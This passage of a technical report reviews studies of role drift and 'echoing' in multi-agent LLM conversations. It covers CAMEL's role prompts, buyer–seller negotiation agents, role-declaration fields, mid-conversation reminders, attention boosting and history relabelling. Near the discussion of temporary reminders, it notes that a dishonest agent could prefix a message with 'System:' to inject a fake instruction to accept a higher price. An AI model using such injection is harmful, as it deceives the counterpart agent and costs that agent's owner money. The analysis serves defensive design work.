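Those conversations also differ from most of MAST's in how the agents are connected. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and some of its failure modes can't occur when each agent has its own context. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have separate contexts and opposing interests, so a low rate of role-breaking in a software team doesn't guarantee that a buyer's agent will keep bargaining for the buyer.

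## Role instructions and declared roles in buyer and seller conversations

A developer can tell an agent its role, and forbid it to take its partner's, in just a few lines of a system prompt. CAMEL's developers tried this in 2023 with pairs of agents that shared a goal. In 2025, Shekkizhar and colleagues tried it with buyer and seller agents, whose goals conflict. They then tested a second technique, having each agent declare its role before every message.

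### CAMEL's paired prompts

A CAMEL conversation starts from an idea and two occupations. In one example, the idea is a program that trades shares, the "user" agent plays a stock trader, and the "assistant" agent plays a Python programmer. A third agent makes the idea more specific by adding that the program should scan social media for opinions about a stock and trade based on what it finds. The trader and the programmer then receive their system prompts and work on the task without human help.

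The two prompts are nearly identical, with the roles swapped. Each names both occupations and refers to the partner as "I", so the programmer's prompt begins "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader". Both continue with "Never flip roles!" The programmer's prompt then adds "Never instruct me!", while the trader's has "You will always instruct me."

The prompts also fix the form of every message:

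| | Stock trader (user agent) | Python programmer (assistant agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Gives one instruction at a time | Carries out the instruction or explains why it can't |
| Start of each message | "Instruction:" | "Solution:" |
| End of each message | "Input:", with any extra information | "Next request." |
| Ending the conversation | Sends a one-word marker when the task is done | Keeps answering until the trader ends it |

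The developers required "Solution:" partly to prevent vague promises, and "Next request." to prompt the trader for another instruction and keep the conversation going. They added the end marker because agents without one could go on thanking each other indefinitely.

Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 25,000 conversations about everyday occupations this way, with ten tasks for each pairing of 50 assistant roles and 50 user roles. Some agents still flipped roles, and some assistants repeated the instruction instead of carrying it out, or replied "I will..." and did nothing. Other pairs kept thanking each other and saying goodbye. The developers also warn that an assistant that asks questions is more likely to end up in charge. However, an assistant that can't ask questions has to guess what an unclear instruction means.

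To back up the prompts, the program ended a conversation if the assistant gave an instruction, if the user agent gave none for three rounds, or if the total reached 40 messages. The first rule may help explain why *Under the Surface* found flips only by user agents, since ending a conversation at the assistant's first instruction left few assistant flips to count.

*CAMEL* also tests whether the conversations produce better work. On 100 tasks, people preferred the two agents' answer in 76.3% of votes and a single GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in 10.4%. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each conversation into the answer people read, and the two agents had exchanged many more messages. The test didn't include a version of CAMEL without the role instructions, so it can't show how much "Never flip roles!" contributed to the result or to keeping the roles apart.

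### Buyers and sellers with private goals

CAMEL's prompts state that both agents share an interest in finishing the task, so the task may still get done if they swap roles. But a buyer's agent that starts working for the seller can cost its owner money.

Shekkizhar and colleagues set up markets for hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent has private goals and tools. For example, the hotel agent can look up rooms and prices and make the booking, while the customer agent can evaluate and save offers. A conversation ends when the agents complete the deal or when each has taken 12 turns.

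The interests of buyers and sellers conflict only in part. If a guest values breakfast at more than it costs the hotel, both sides can gain when the guest pays extra for it. So a customer agent that agrees to a higher price has not necessarily abandoned its role.

The 22 customer configurations used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with the reasoning models set to low, medium or high effort. Each configuration faced three sellers, which ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, for a total of 66 pairings. With three markets and three versions of the role instructions, there were 594 possible combinations and just over 2,500 conversations, or about four per combination. Averages over many combinations are reasonably reliable, but a rate for one model in one market with one prompt would mean little.

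### How often customers echoed

Echoing rates depended heavily on the customer's model:

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73%, depending on the market |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% on average |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the market |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the market |

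These figures rest on the GPT-4o judge's verdicts.

For Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the echoing rate varied by about 43 percentage points between markets. Nearly every model echoed least when buying supplies. The researchers suggest this is because both agents in that market represent companies, which is closer to the business roles in the models' training data. Still, one of the most complete role reversals occurred there. A customer agent running on o3 at high effort was supposed to buy battery cells. When the supplier couldn't find them in its catalogue, the customer announced "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and offered to sell the supplier 100,000 cells for $320,000.

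Letting models reason before they replied made little difference to echoing, which averaged 32.8% with reasoning and 37.7% without it. Those averages cover different sets of models, but the researchers also found little improvement when they compared versions of the same model. More reasoning effort didn't help either, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. In the reasoning text the researchers examined, models seldom checked whether a planned reply suited the agent's role.

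GPT-4o was one of the three steady sellers, but it echoed in 58% of car sales when it played the customer. Comparing the same model in both roles gives stronger support for the idea that training favours business roles than comparing customers with sellers overall. It still isn't a clean test, because the two sides also have different tools and instructions.

Echoing was rarer in the medical consultations, where the doctor and patient agents both score well if the patient gets good care. With no price to argue over, they have less reason to disagree, so the doctor's authority may not be the only thing that keeps their roles distinct. When a patient agent did echo, it spoke as if it were the medical expert. One patient agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash told the doctor, "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like". The doctor thanked it for the details and continued the consultation.

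Shekkizhar and colleagues found that most models began echoing, on average, between turn 6.9 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) and turn 8.9 (Gemini-2.5-Pro). Conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the first slip usually came about two turns before the end, when the agents were confirming the details and saying goodbye. This timing fits the idea that instructions fade, but at that stage a customer and a hotel also have almost the same things to say, and a small change of wording turns "I'll take the room" into "your room is confirmed".

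The number of turns and the stage of the sale therefore advance together in this experiment. Longer negotiations could show which one leads to echoing. If agents took until turn 20 to reach a deal, echoing should still begin around turn 8 if the cause is the prompt's fading influence, but near turn 20 if the cause is confusion over closing phrases.

### Three levels of role instruction

Each customer agent had one of three role descriptions, followed by the same goals, requirements and scoring rule. The researchers call the levels minimal, behavioural and identity boundary. For the hotel customer, they print these versions in full:

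| Level | What the customer agent reads |
|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a customer agent." |
| Behavioural | It is booking a room and should "act as someone who needs accommodation" and wants the best value |
| Identity boundary | It represents only the customer and is "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals" |

The study's main text describes each level as an addition to the one before, but in the full prompts, the strongest version drops the sentence about acting as someone who needs a room. The hotel agent's prompt also has three levels, and the strongest makes the agent responsible for revenue and not for the customer's budget. If both agents' prompts changed together, some of any improvement could come from the changes to the hotel agent's prompt.

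Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that stronger role instructions reduced echoing but left "substantial" rates. They also compare instruction levels within each model, but only large changes would be detectable there. If the conversations were spread evenly, a model with one configuration, such as GPT-4o, had about 38 at each level, so an apparent drop from 40% to 30% would have a margin of error of roughly ±20 percentage points. The results are better evidence that echoing persists despite an explicit prohibition than of how much the prohibition reduces it.

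The unchanged parts of the prompt may have undermined the revisions. Every version of the hotel customer's prompt includes the sentence "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments," although a guest has no control over room assignments. The hotel agent's prompt has nearly the same sentence, with "upselling rooms" at the end. The customer's prompt also includes the promise of a "commission" and labels money saved as "Profit". The title "customer agent" is ambiguous too, since it could mean someone who works for a customer or someone who serves customers for a business.

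The strongest version also introduces a contradiction, because its first line says the agent is booking a room "for yourself" while the unchanged instructions say it is booking "on behalf of a human".

A buyer agent that welcomes guests after reading this prompt is still making a mistake, and GPT-5 rarely made it. The researchers argue that echoing isn't just a product of poor experimental design, partly because it persisted across all three prompts, but their argument would be stronger if at least one prompt had removed the seller's vocabulary. A simpler test would call the agent "the buyer", give it a spending limit, and delete the lines about commission and room assignments.

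None of the three levels gives the agents different voices. The customer's and hotel agent's prompts contain the same instruction to "be conversational and friendly" and to sound natural and human-like. To make the agents sound different, a developer would need to replace that instruction in at least one prompt, for example by telling the customer to write short, impatient messages.

### Staying in role and getting a good deal

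An agent can stay in role and still make a poor deal. The scoring rule for hotel customers gives one point for every dollar under $150 a night and takes one away for every dollar over. It adds five points for Wi-Fi and three each for breakfast and late checkout. If the customers in three of the published conversations all had these requirements, their deals would score as follows:

| Customer's model | Did it echo? | Deal | Score |
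|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes, after the deal | $140 with Wi-Fi, breakfast and late checkout | 10 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 21 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Yes, before the deal | $160 with Wi-Fi and late checkout | −10 + 5 + 3 = −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | $175 with Wi-Fi and breakfast | −25 + 5 + 3 = −17 |

The researchers use the Claude conversation as their example of an agent that kept its role. The customer agent complained that $170 was stretching its budget and asked for breakfast at no extra cost, then accepted $175 with breakfast as "much more reasonable". It sounded like a buyer throughout but got the worst deal of the three.

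Three selected conversations can't show how echoing affects prices in general, and the Gemini-2.5-Pro customer also faced a different hotel model. A useful test would compare the customer's average score with and without echoing across many conversations between the same two models. The researchers found that the value of deals varied considerably within a single set-up, but causes other than echoing, such as weak bargaining, could explain this.

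Echoing can also change an agent's decisions without changing its wording much. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer*, an article about the company's plans for trade between agents, describes a customer returning shoes that don't fit. The customer's agent asks for a full refund, then calls the shop's 15% restocking fee reasonable and suggests that the shop charge more. By the end, both agents agree that the customer should keep the shoes and pay a 25% fee. The customer's agent never claims to be the shop, so the GPT-4o judge might not flag the failure. The article presents the exchange as an example of what the company found in testing, but doesn't report how often such failures occurred.

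### Declaring the role before every message

The second technique makes each agent state its role every time it replies. Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to have two fields. The first, "role", holds a short description of the agent's identity. The second, "message", holds the reply itself. A customer agent's output might look like this:

```
{
  "role": "Customer booking a hotel room within a budget",
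  "message": "Could you include breakfast at $145?"
}
```

The program then removes the role field and sends only the message to the other agent, so the hotel never sees the declaration and the conversation reads normally.

Because the role field comes before the message field, the words "Customer booking a hotel room" are only a few tokens back when the customer agent starts its message, however long the conversation has become. This could help if the system prompt loses influence over time, because it restates the role, or if agents are copying their partners, because it puts other text between the partner's message and the reply. An improvement would therefore fit either explanation.

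CAMEL's "Solution:" label works similarly, because it also opens each message with a word that belongs to one role. But CAMEL's format was only a prompt instruction, and in *Under the Surface* the agents often dropped it shortly before a flip. When a developer enforces the two fields through structured output, a mode that restricts a model's text to a given format, the agent can't leave out the role field, but it can still fill it in wrongly. For example, a customer agent that has already lost its role might describe itself as a "hotel booking assistant" and then write a message to match.

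The program could fix that weakness by allowing only one value in the field, such as "buyer", so that the declaration is always correct. Another simple fix would be to leave the field open and use it to detect role errors, comparing each answer with the assigned role and asking for a new reply when they differ.

With the two-field format, echoing fell to about 9% across the three markets. The fair comparison is with the same models writing ordinary messages. The study's highest rate, 70%, came from the Gemini models, which weren't in this trial. The researchers left them out because they had found that Gemini couldn't combine tools with structured output.

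Several of the remaining models had little room to improve. In ordinary conversations across the three markets, GPT-4o echoed in about 33% of conversations on average, GPT-4.1 in about 9% and GPT-5 in about 6%, using the middle of the reported ranges for the last two. An equal mix of the three would echo in about 16% of conversations before any change to the format. A drop from 16% to 9% would be useful but far smaller than a drop from 70%. The 16% is only a rough guide, because a mix with more models that echo often would start higher.

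### Whether the declaration or the format helped

The two-field format changes more than one thing. It makes the agent declare its role, but it also makes the agent write in a structured format and produce some text before its reply. Any of these could affect echoing, and the researchers compared the full format only with ordinary messages. A few more versions would separate the possibilities:

| Format | What it would test |
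|---|---|
| A message field alone | Whether structured output reduces echoing without a declaration |
| A date field, then the message | Whether any text before the reply is enough |
| The message, then the role field | Whether the role has to come first |
| A role line in plain text, then the message | Whether the declaration works without structured output |

The first version matters most because it could lower the echoing rate even if the customer bargained exactly as before. A model that fills in a form may write shorter, drier messages than one that is chatting, and so may leave out closing lines such as "We look forward to welcoming you", which the judge treats as signs of echoing. Checking the final prices as well as the judge's verdicts would help to rule this out.

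There is also some evidence that declaring a role isn't always enough. In the o3 supplies example, the model's reasoning included the words "As a customer agent", but the agent still wrote a supplier's proposal. However, those words were a passing remark in a long stretch of reasoning, and they repeated the ambiguous title from the prompt. A field with the word "buyer" directly before every message might have more effect.

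The plain-text version in the last row of the table would also have let the Gemini models take part. Each agent would start its reply with a line such as "Role: buyer", and the program would delete that line before passing the message on. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in about two-thirds of its conversations, so a large effect would be easy to detect.

The choice of model may matter as much as the format. With ordinary messages, GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations, about the same as the average for the models that used the two fields. Salesforce argues that businesses can't solve such problems just by investing in more sophisticated models. Echoing stayed about the same across levels of reasoning effort, which supports that view, but the gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 counts against it. Salesforce also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it plans to build structured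 message formats into its own agent product.

All the models in the echoing study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 9% and the rates for ordinary messages may not hold for models released in 2026. Newer models don't necessarily echo less, since Gemini-2.5-Flash came out after GPT-4o and the Llama models but echoed more than any of them. A developer can check a current model at little cost by running the same negotiation a few hundred times, half with the role field and half without, and comparing the echoing rates and the prices.

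## Repeating the role during the conversation

In the two-field format, an agent restates its own role before each message. A program can instead add a role reminder or the full role text to the agent's context partway through the conversation. This works with any model, including those a developer can access only through a provider's interface.

### Repeating the prompt or boosting attention to it

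Li and colleagues tested repetition on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Their benchmark has 100 system prompts, each with a probe question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe question is "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and the score is the estimated probability that the answer is in French. Two copies of the model talk for eight rounds. The researchers then return to each round, replace the partner's message with the probe question and score the agent's new answer.

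Average scores fell as the conversations went on. The researchers also asked the agent its partner's probe question and scored the answer against the partner's instruction, and those scores rose. For example, if the partner was instructed to be constantly joyful, an agent with the French instruction would tend to use less French and sound more joyful. Copying doesn't fully explain the drift, since agents also drifted when their partners had no instructions to copy.

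To look for a cause, the researchers measured how much attention the model gave its system prompt. Attention comes from many separate units called heads, and within each head the weights on all the tokens so far add up to 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ at step $t$, and the system prompt has $|s_B|$ tokens, the prompt's share of the attention is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s_B|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

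The researchers plotted this share for one head of a smaller Llama 2 model over 12 conversations. It stayed roughly level while the agent wrote a message, but dropped sharply between the agent's messages, after the partner's reply. If the share fell only because attention was spread over more tokens, it would decline smoothly, whoever wrote them. One head is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that the best time for a reminder is between the partner's message and the agent's reply.

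Li and colleagues compared two main ways to restore the prompt's influence. System prompt repetition inserts the whole prompt again before the partner's messages, either every time or with some chosen probability. Split-softmax, their own method, adds no text and instead changes the attention weights while the model is writing:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{new weight} &= \alpha_{t,i} \times \pi(t)^{k-1} \\ \text{new weight} &= \alpha_{t,i} \times \frac{1 - \pi(t)^{k}}{1 - \pi(t)} \end{aligned}$$

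The top line applies to the system prompt's tokens and the bottom line to all the others. The new weights still add up to 1, because the prompt's share becomes $\pi^k$ and the other tokens' share becomes $1-\pi^k$. The developer chooses $k$ between 0 and 1. At $k = 1$ the weights stay the same, and smaller values give the prompt more weight.

If $k = 0.5$, the new share of attention is the square root of the old one. Early in a conversation, a share of 0.16 becomes 0.40, which is 2.5 times as large. Later, when the share has fallen to 0.01, it becomes 0.10, which is ten times as large. The boost grows as the original share shrinks, but the adjusted share still falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

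Either method can worsen a model's performance on other tasks, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered accuracy by the same amount on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Split-softmax kept the agent to its instructions as well as repetition or better. It did best in the early rounds, while repetition did best in the later ones. The falling share in the example may explain this, because repetition puts a fresh copy of the prompt near the end of the context. A third method, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. It worked very well in the first round and poorly after that.

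The comparison used only five system prompts and one model. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internal computations, which most commercial providers don't offer. Repetition works without that access, but it takes up a substantial part of the context.

### Temporary reminders for a simulated student

Leins and colleagues tested reminders on four 2026 models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. They used the simulated student whose ADHD symptoms are rated by four LLM judges after every four messages. They ran each model 25 times for every combination of six conditions and two symptom levels, for a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each.

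One condition had no reminders. The others used three kinds of text:

- **Full re-injection** repeats the whole persona prompt, about 165 words.
- **The short reminder** has two sentences. It tells the student to remember the persona in the system prompt and to continue in a way that reflects it.
- **Behaviour-specific instructions** come from a separate model, the monitor. It reads the persona, the last four messages and a table of the student's first and current scores on each of the 18 symptom items. It then writes two to four sentences about what the student should express more or less.

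The researchers tested re-injection and the short reminder on two schedules. On the fixed schedule, the program added the text after messages 8, 16 and 24. On the triggered schedule, it could add the text after any rating from message 8 to message 24, but only if the total score differed from the first rating by about 4.3 points or more. The researchers tested behaviour-specific instructions only on the triggered schedule.

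In every case, the program put the text into the student's context as a temporary message with the "user" label and the prefix "System:". The student could use it in the next reply, and then the program removed it. The friend never saw the message, and it did not appear in the transcript.

| Condition | Mean score at first rating | Mean score at last rating | Change per rating after the second | Reduction in drift rate |
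|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Full re-injection, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full re-injection, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Behaviour-specific, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The last column compares rates of decline. Without reminders, the score fell by 2.39 points per rating, and with fixed re-injection by 1.56. The difference is 0.83 points, and

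$$\frac{2.39 - 1.56}{2.39} \approx 0.35$$

These rates start at the second rating because no reminder could take effect before then. The group without reminders lost 2.39 points per step over the last five steps, or about 12 of the 20 points it lost in total. It lost the other 8 in the first eight messages, before the program intervened in any group. Over the whole conversation, fixed re-injection cut the average loss from 19.9 points to 13.1, or by 34%. Behaviour-specific instructions cut it to 7.7, a reduction of 61%, compared with 87% when measured from the second rating.

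Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. The difference was statistically reliable for both symptom levels combined, but not for either level alone. For the student with moderate symptoms, the short reminder didn't clearly beat no reminder. A model may need the details again when the persona is subtle, and "remember your persona" doesn't repeat them.

### How long a reminder lasts

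On the fixed schedule, the student's score rose by 0.8 points on average across steps that followed a re-injection and fell by 5.2 across steps that didn't. For the short reminder, the average changes were −0.6 and −4.8.

The steep early drop accounts for part of those large falls. If that drop was about 8 points, as in the group without reminders, the ratings still fell by nearly 4 points at each of the two later steps without a re-injection. That is faster than the 2.39 points per step in the group without reminders, so the student was quickly losing what it had gained. By the fourth and sixth ratings, which followed the steps without a re-injection, the two groups no longer differed reliably.

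The benefit of a re-injection therefore seems to wear off after a reply or two. The ratings may understate the immediate effect, because each rating covers two of the student's replies and the program added the text before only one of them.

This also helps explain why triggering reminders when drift was detected brought no reliable advantage. The triggered versions declined more slowly by 0.11 points per rating, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29. They did better at the fourth and sixth ratings, where the fixed schedule had just skipped a reminder. The ratings seem to depend on how recently the agent got a reminder, regardless of what prompted the program to send it.

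The trigger also had little chance to be selective, because an ordinary first step lowered the score by about 8 points, well over the threshold. The program therefore sent the short reminder a median of five times out of a possible five, and the full persona a median of four times. With a higher threshold, it would send fewer of either, but the student would drift further before each one.

In a separate set of runs, Leins and colleagues used five fixed reminders instead of three. At the sixth rating, scores were higher with five reminders than with three, by 3.4 points for the short reminder and 4.6 for re-injection. By the last rating, which came just after a reminder in both schedules, the gaps had shrunk to 1.3 and 0.3 points. The obvious next test is a reminder before every reply, starting in the first few messages instead of after the eighth.

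### What the 87% measures

The behaviour-specific instructions had an advantage over the other reminders because the monitor received the student's score on each of the 18 symptom items that the judges then used to measure success. If the score for losing things drops, for example, the monitor can tell the student to mention a lost worksheet, and the next total will rise whether or not the student has become more convincing. Leins and colleagues raise this possibility.

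A fairer test would show the monitor nine of the items and score the student on the other nine. If scores on the hidden items also stayed high, the instructions would be preserving the persona and not just raising scores on the items the monitor sees. The study also didn't assess how natural the conversations were. People could read the transcripts to check this, since an agent that names a new symptom in every message might score well but sound like a caricature.

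The instructions also differed from the other reminders in that they fitted the current topic, drew on the scores, and were written by a second model. Testing a monitor that saw the persona and the recent messages but not the scores would show how much the scores contribute.

Some of the benefit is probably real, though. A student who has already described drifting off in a lecture may have no occasion to do so again. An instruction about the current exchange can provide one, which the persona text doesn't. The researchers suggest that an agent may still have its persona description available but fail to act on it in a new situation. If so, explaining how the description applies would help more than repeating it, which is the pattern they found.

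The results may not carry over to other pairs of agents. The study uses only one type of persona, and its two symptom levels differ only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". The friend is an attentive listener whose prompt asks for short replies, open questions and no stories of its own. Nothing in the conversation encourages the student to take on a different role, whereas a hotel agent keeps producing sales talk that a customer agent can copy. The study provides evidence about persona drift but little about echoing or role flipping.

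It also gives only partial evidence about voice. The symptom scale measures some conversational habits, such as interrupting, but the student could gradually adopt the friend's vocabulary without a change in score.

### A refresh that leaked into the conversation

In the buyer and seller experiments, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing became more likely as conversations went on, so they tried repeating each agent's role every few turns. Their program took the agent's own latest message in the history and appended the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction" and the role text from the system prompt.

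The agents started to write this text themselves. In the published example, a customer agent takes the hotel's role. It tells the hotel "I've saved your booking details", confirms the reservation and asks if it can help with anything else. Underneath, it adds the heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent", but this does not correct the mistake.

The placement of the added text explains much of this. Under the "assistant" label, the text counted as the agent's own earlier writing. If the agent's last message ended with a heading and a role statement, its next one may well do the same. A model also writes from beginning to end, so a role statement at the bottom of a message can't influence the sentences above it.

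The leaked sentence could also mislead the hotel agent into treating itself as a customer. In the customer agent's system prompt, "you" means the customer agent, but when the hotel agent receives the sentence in a message, "you" appears to mean the hotel agent.

| | Identity refresh | Temporary message |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text goes | At the end of the agent's own last message | In a separate message |
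| Label | "assistant" | "user", with the prefix "System:" |
| How long it stays | For the rest of the conversation | For one reply |
| Can the partner see it? | Yes, once the agent copies it | No |

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a reminder should be kept out of the visible conversation and should come before an agent loses its role. The temporary messages in the student experiment were hidden, and they slowed drift even though they came after it had begun. The role field is consistent with this conclusion because it is also hidden from the partner and comes before each message.

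The two reminder experiments differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, including their models, roles and measures. The researchers also give no echoing rate for the refresh. They write that it often increased role confusion, but their one example shows only that it failed to correct an agent that was already echoing. The refresh in that example repeated the minimal role description, which was unlikely to clarify the role because its title, "customer agent", is ambiguous.

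Running the hotel negotiations again with a temporary reminder message would show whether reminders can prevent echoing. If the reminder is sent under the "user" label, the agent might mistake it for something its negotiating partner wrote, because the partner's messages also arrive under that label. A dishonest partner could exploit this by starting a message with "System:" and inventing an instruction to accept a higher price. A separate label for standing instructions would be safer, where the model's provider offers one.

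### Why off-role replies make later ones worse

A reminder can't remove an agent's earlier out-of-role replies, and those replies affect its later ones. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing the replies in a model's history. They used 28 instructions that a program can check, such as "Start each response with the word 'Hello'", and filled the conversation with questions and answers from existing collections.

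In one version, every earlier reply followed the instruction, so "Purple" became "Hello, Purple." In a second, every earlier reply broke the instruction, and in a third the researchers left the replies unchanged. They then asked a final question and checked the answer. Conversations had up to 50 pairs of user messages and model replies, or 100 turns as this report counts them elsewhere.

All four models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, complied most when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and far less when those replies had broken it. The gap mattered more in longer conversations.

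At 50 turns, the question-and-answer conversations averaged 4,745 tokens when the replies followed the instruction and 4,865 when they broke it. The model had almost the same amount of text to spread its attention over in both cases, so the prompt's influence fading with length can't explain this difference in results. The model must also be continuing the pattern in its own earlier replies, as the feedback explanation predicts.

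Reminders should therefore start early. In the student experiment, the first one came after eight messages, when the history already held several replies with weakening symptoms. Those replies outnumbered the one good reply that followed a reminder, which may be why the reminder's benefit faded so quickly. A reminder before the second or third reply could keep the weaker examples from building up.

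Robinette and colleagues also tried six remedies, including repeating the instruction and summarising the conversation, and reported improvements of up to 79%. That figure is the best result across several methods and settings, so repetition alone may not match it. Their instructions each concern a single feature of the output, which is easier to restore than a whole character or a bargaining position.

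### Goal reminders for simulated customers

Reminders might still help customer agents, despite the identity refresh results. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders on simulated customers dealing with a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a standard test of service agents. Each customer has a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. In half of the comparison, the program restated that goal at turns 4 and 7.

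The researchers measured how far each customer's model departed from GPT-4.1 when both had the same goal and history. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token and is zero when the probabilities are identical. Another model, o1, rated each message from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's profile, goal and situation.

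| Customer's model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Rating without reminders | Rating with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the ratings rose by 16% to 27%. The ratings are more useful, because a customer can phrase things differently from GPT-4.1 and still pursue its goal. Neither result shows whether the customers were more likely to get what they wanted.

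The exact figures are doubtful because another table in the paper lists the 8B Llama model without reminders at a divergence of 0.42 and a rating of 4.1, instead of 5.83 and 2.84. Reminders do better in both tables, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

Dongre and colleagues also argue that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders then lower. They fit a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$, and take a negative $b$ as a sign that something pulls the divergence back. Adding $D_t$ to both sides gives

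$$D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t$$

When $b$ is close to −1, the second term almost disappears, and the next value hardly depends on the current one. Random numbers scattered around a fixed average would also give a $b$ near −1. For Llama 3.1 70B, $b$ was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them, so the fit is weak evidence of a restoring force. The estimated stable level for this model also rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

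A simpler reading is that the customers' divergence stayed roughly level from the start, and the reminders improved their behaviour even though there was little drift to reverse. The simulated student, by contrast, lost nearly three-quarters of its initial score without reminders. Leins and colleagues suggest that a service agent's questions keep bringing up the customer's goal, while the student's friend never mentions the persona. A question such as "Which keyboard would you like instead?" is already a kind of reminder.

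### The cost in tokens and extra calls

None of these studies reports how many tokens its reminders use in total, but the prompts in the student experiment allow an estimate. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, the full persona with its opening phrase is about 220 tokens and the short reminder is about 25. The student writes 14 replies in each conversation.

| Reminder | Extra tokens the student's model reads | Extra calls to other models |
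|---|---|---|
| Short reminder, three times | 75 | 0 |
| Full persona, three times | 660 | 0 |
| Full persona, before every reply | 3,100 | 0 |
| Behaviour-specific instructions, three times | Two to four sentences each time | About 27 |

Removing each reminder after one reply keeps these numbers low. If the three copies of the persona stayed in the history, the model would reread each one for every later reply. It would read the persona 18 times instead of three, or about 4,000 tokens instead of 660.

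The overhead of the behaviour-specific instructions comes from extra model calls. Four judges rate the student at each of the first six checkpoints, which takes 24 calls, and the monitor makes a median of three more. The total is nearly twice the number of calls needed for the student's own replies. A single judge was almost as consistent as the average of four, so a developer could probably use one judge and make only about nine extra calls.

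A trigger for ordinary reminders requires the same 24 ratings, and in this experiment it did not reliably outperform a fixed schedule. For a long role-play, a developer could skip the ratings and add the full persona before every reply, which would use about 3,100 tokens over the whole conversation.

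## Rewriting the shared history from each agent's point of view

Relabelling changes only who each earlier message appears to come from, whereas reminders add text to an agent's context. Luo and Laban built relabelling into SPASM, their program for generating dialogues between a client and a listener, and call it egocentric context projection. In their test, annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary shared history, depending on the models, and in none with relabelled histories. How useful this result is to other developers depends on what the ordinary history looked like.

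### How the relabelling works

The program keeps one master list of messages. Each entry pairs the speaker's fixed identity $s_k$ with the text $c_k$, so after $t$ messages the list is

$$H_t = \big((s_1, c_1), (s_2, c_2), \ldots, (s_t, c_t)\big)$$

This list contains no "user" or "assistant" labels. Each time agent $i$ has to write, the program makes a copy and replaces every speaker with a label from agent $i$'s point of view:

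$$\phi_i(s) = \begin{cases} \text{self} & \text{if } s = i \\ \text{partner} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The text and the order stay the same. In an example from Luo and Laban, a listener talks to an overwhelmed student:

| Stored message | Listener's view | Client's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listener: invites the client to share anything | self | partner |
| 2. Client: feels overwhelmed by midterms | partner | self |
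| 3. Listener: asks what usually helps | self | partner |
| 4. Client: feels stuck and behind everyone else | partner | self |

The listener writes next, so the program builds the listener's view. It stores the reply under the listener's name and then builds the client's view, which now ends with a fifth message labelled "partner".

In a chat model, the "self" label would naturally become "assistant" and "partner" would become "user", as in a correctly built hotel negotiation. The paper doesn't say whether SPASM converts the labels this way or writes the words "self" and "partner" into the text.

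### What happened to echoing

Luo and Laban gave the same personas both kinds of history. They used 50 personas, with three conversations each and at most 20 messages per conversation. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus each played both parts, which made nine pairings. With the ordinary history, human annotators found echoing at these rates:

| Client's model | Listener on GPT-4o-mini | Listener on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Listener on Qwen-Plus |
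|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With relabelled histories, the rate was zero in all nine.

The annotators read every relabelled conversation but only 50 ordinary ones per pairing, which makes the ordinary rates less precise but doesn't bias them. In the bottom-left pairing, 9% of 50 is only four or five conversations, so chance could explain a fall to zero, though not a fall from 82%.

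According to the table caption, people checked only the conversations that the LLM judge had flagged. This can't be right for the ordinary histories, because people found more echoing than the judge did in most pairings, so they must have read conversations it had not flagged. The fuller account in the main text is therefore more likely to be correct for the relabelled conversations too.

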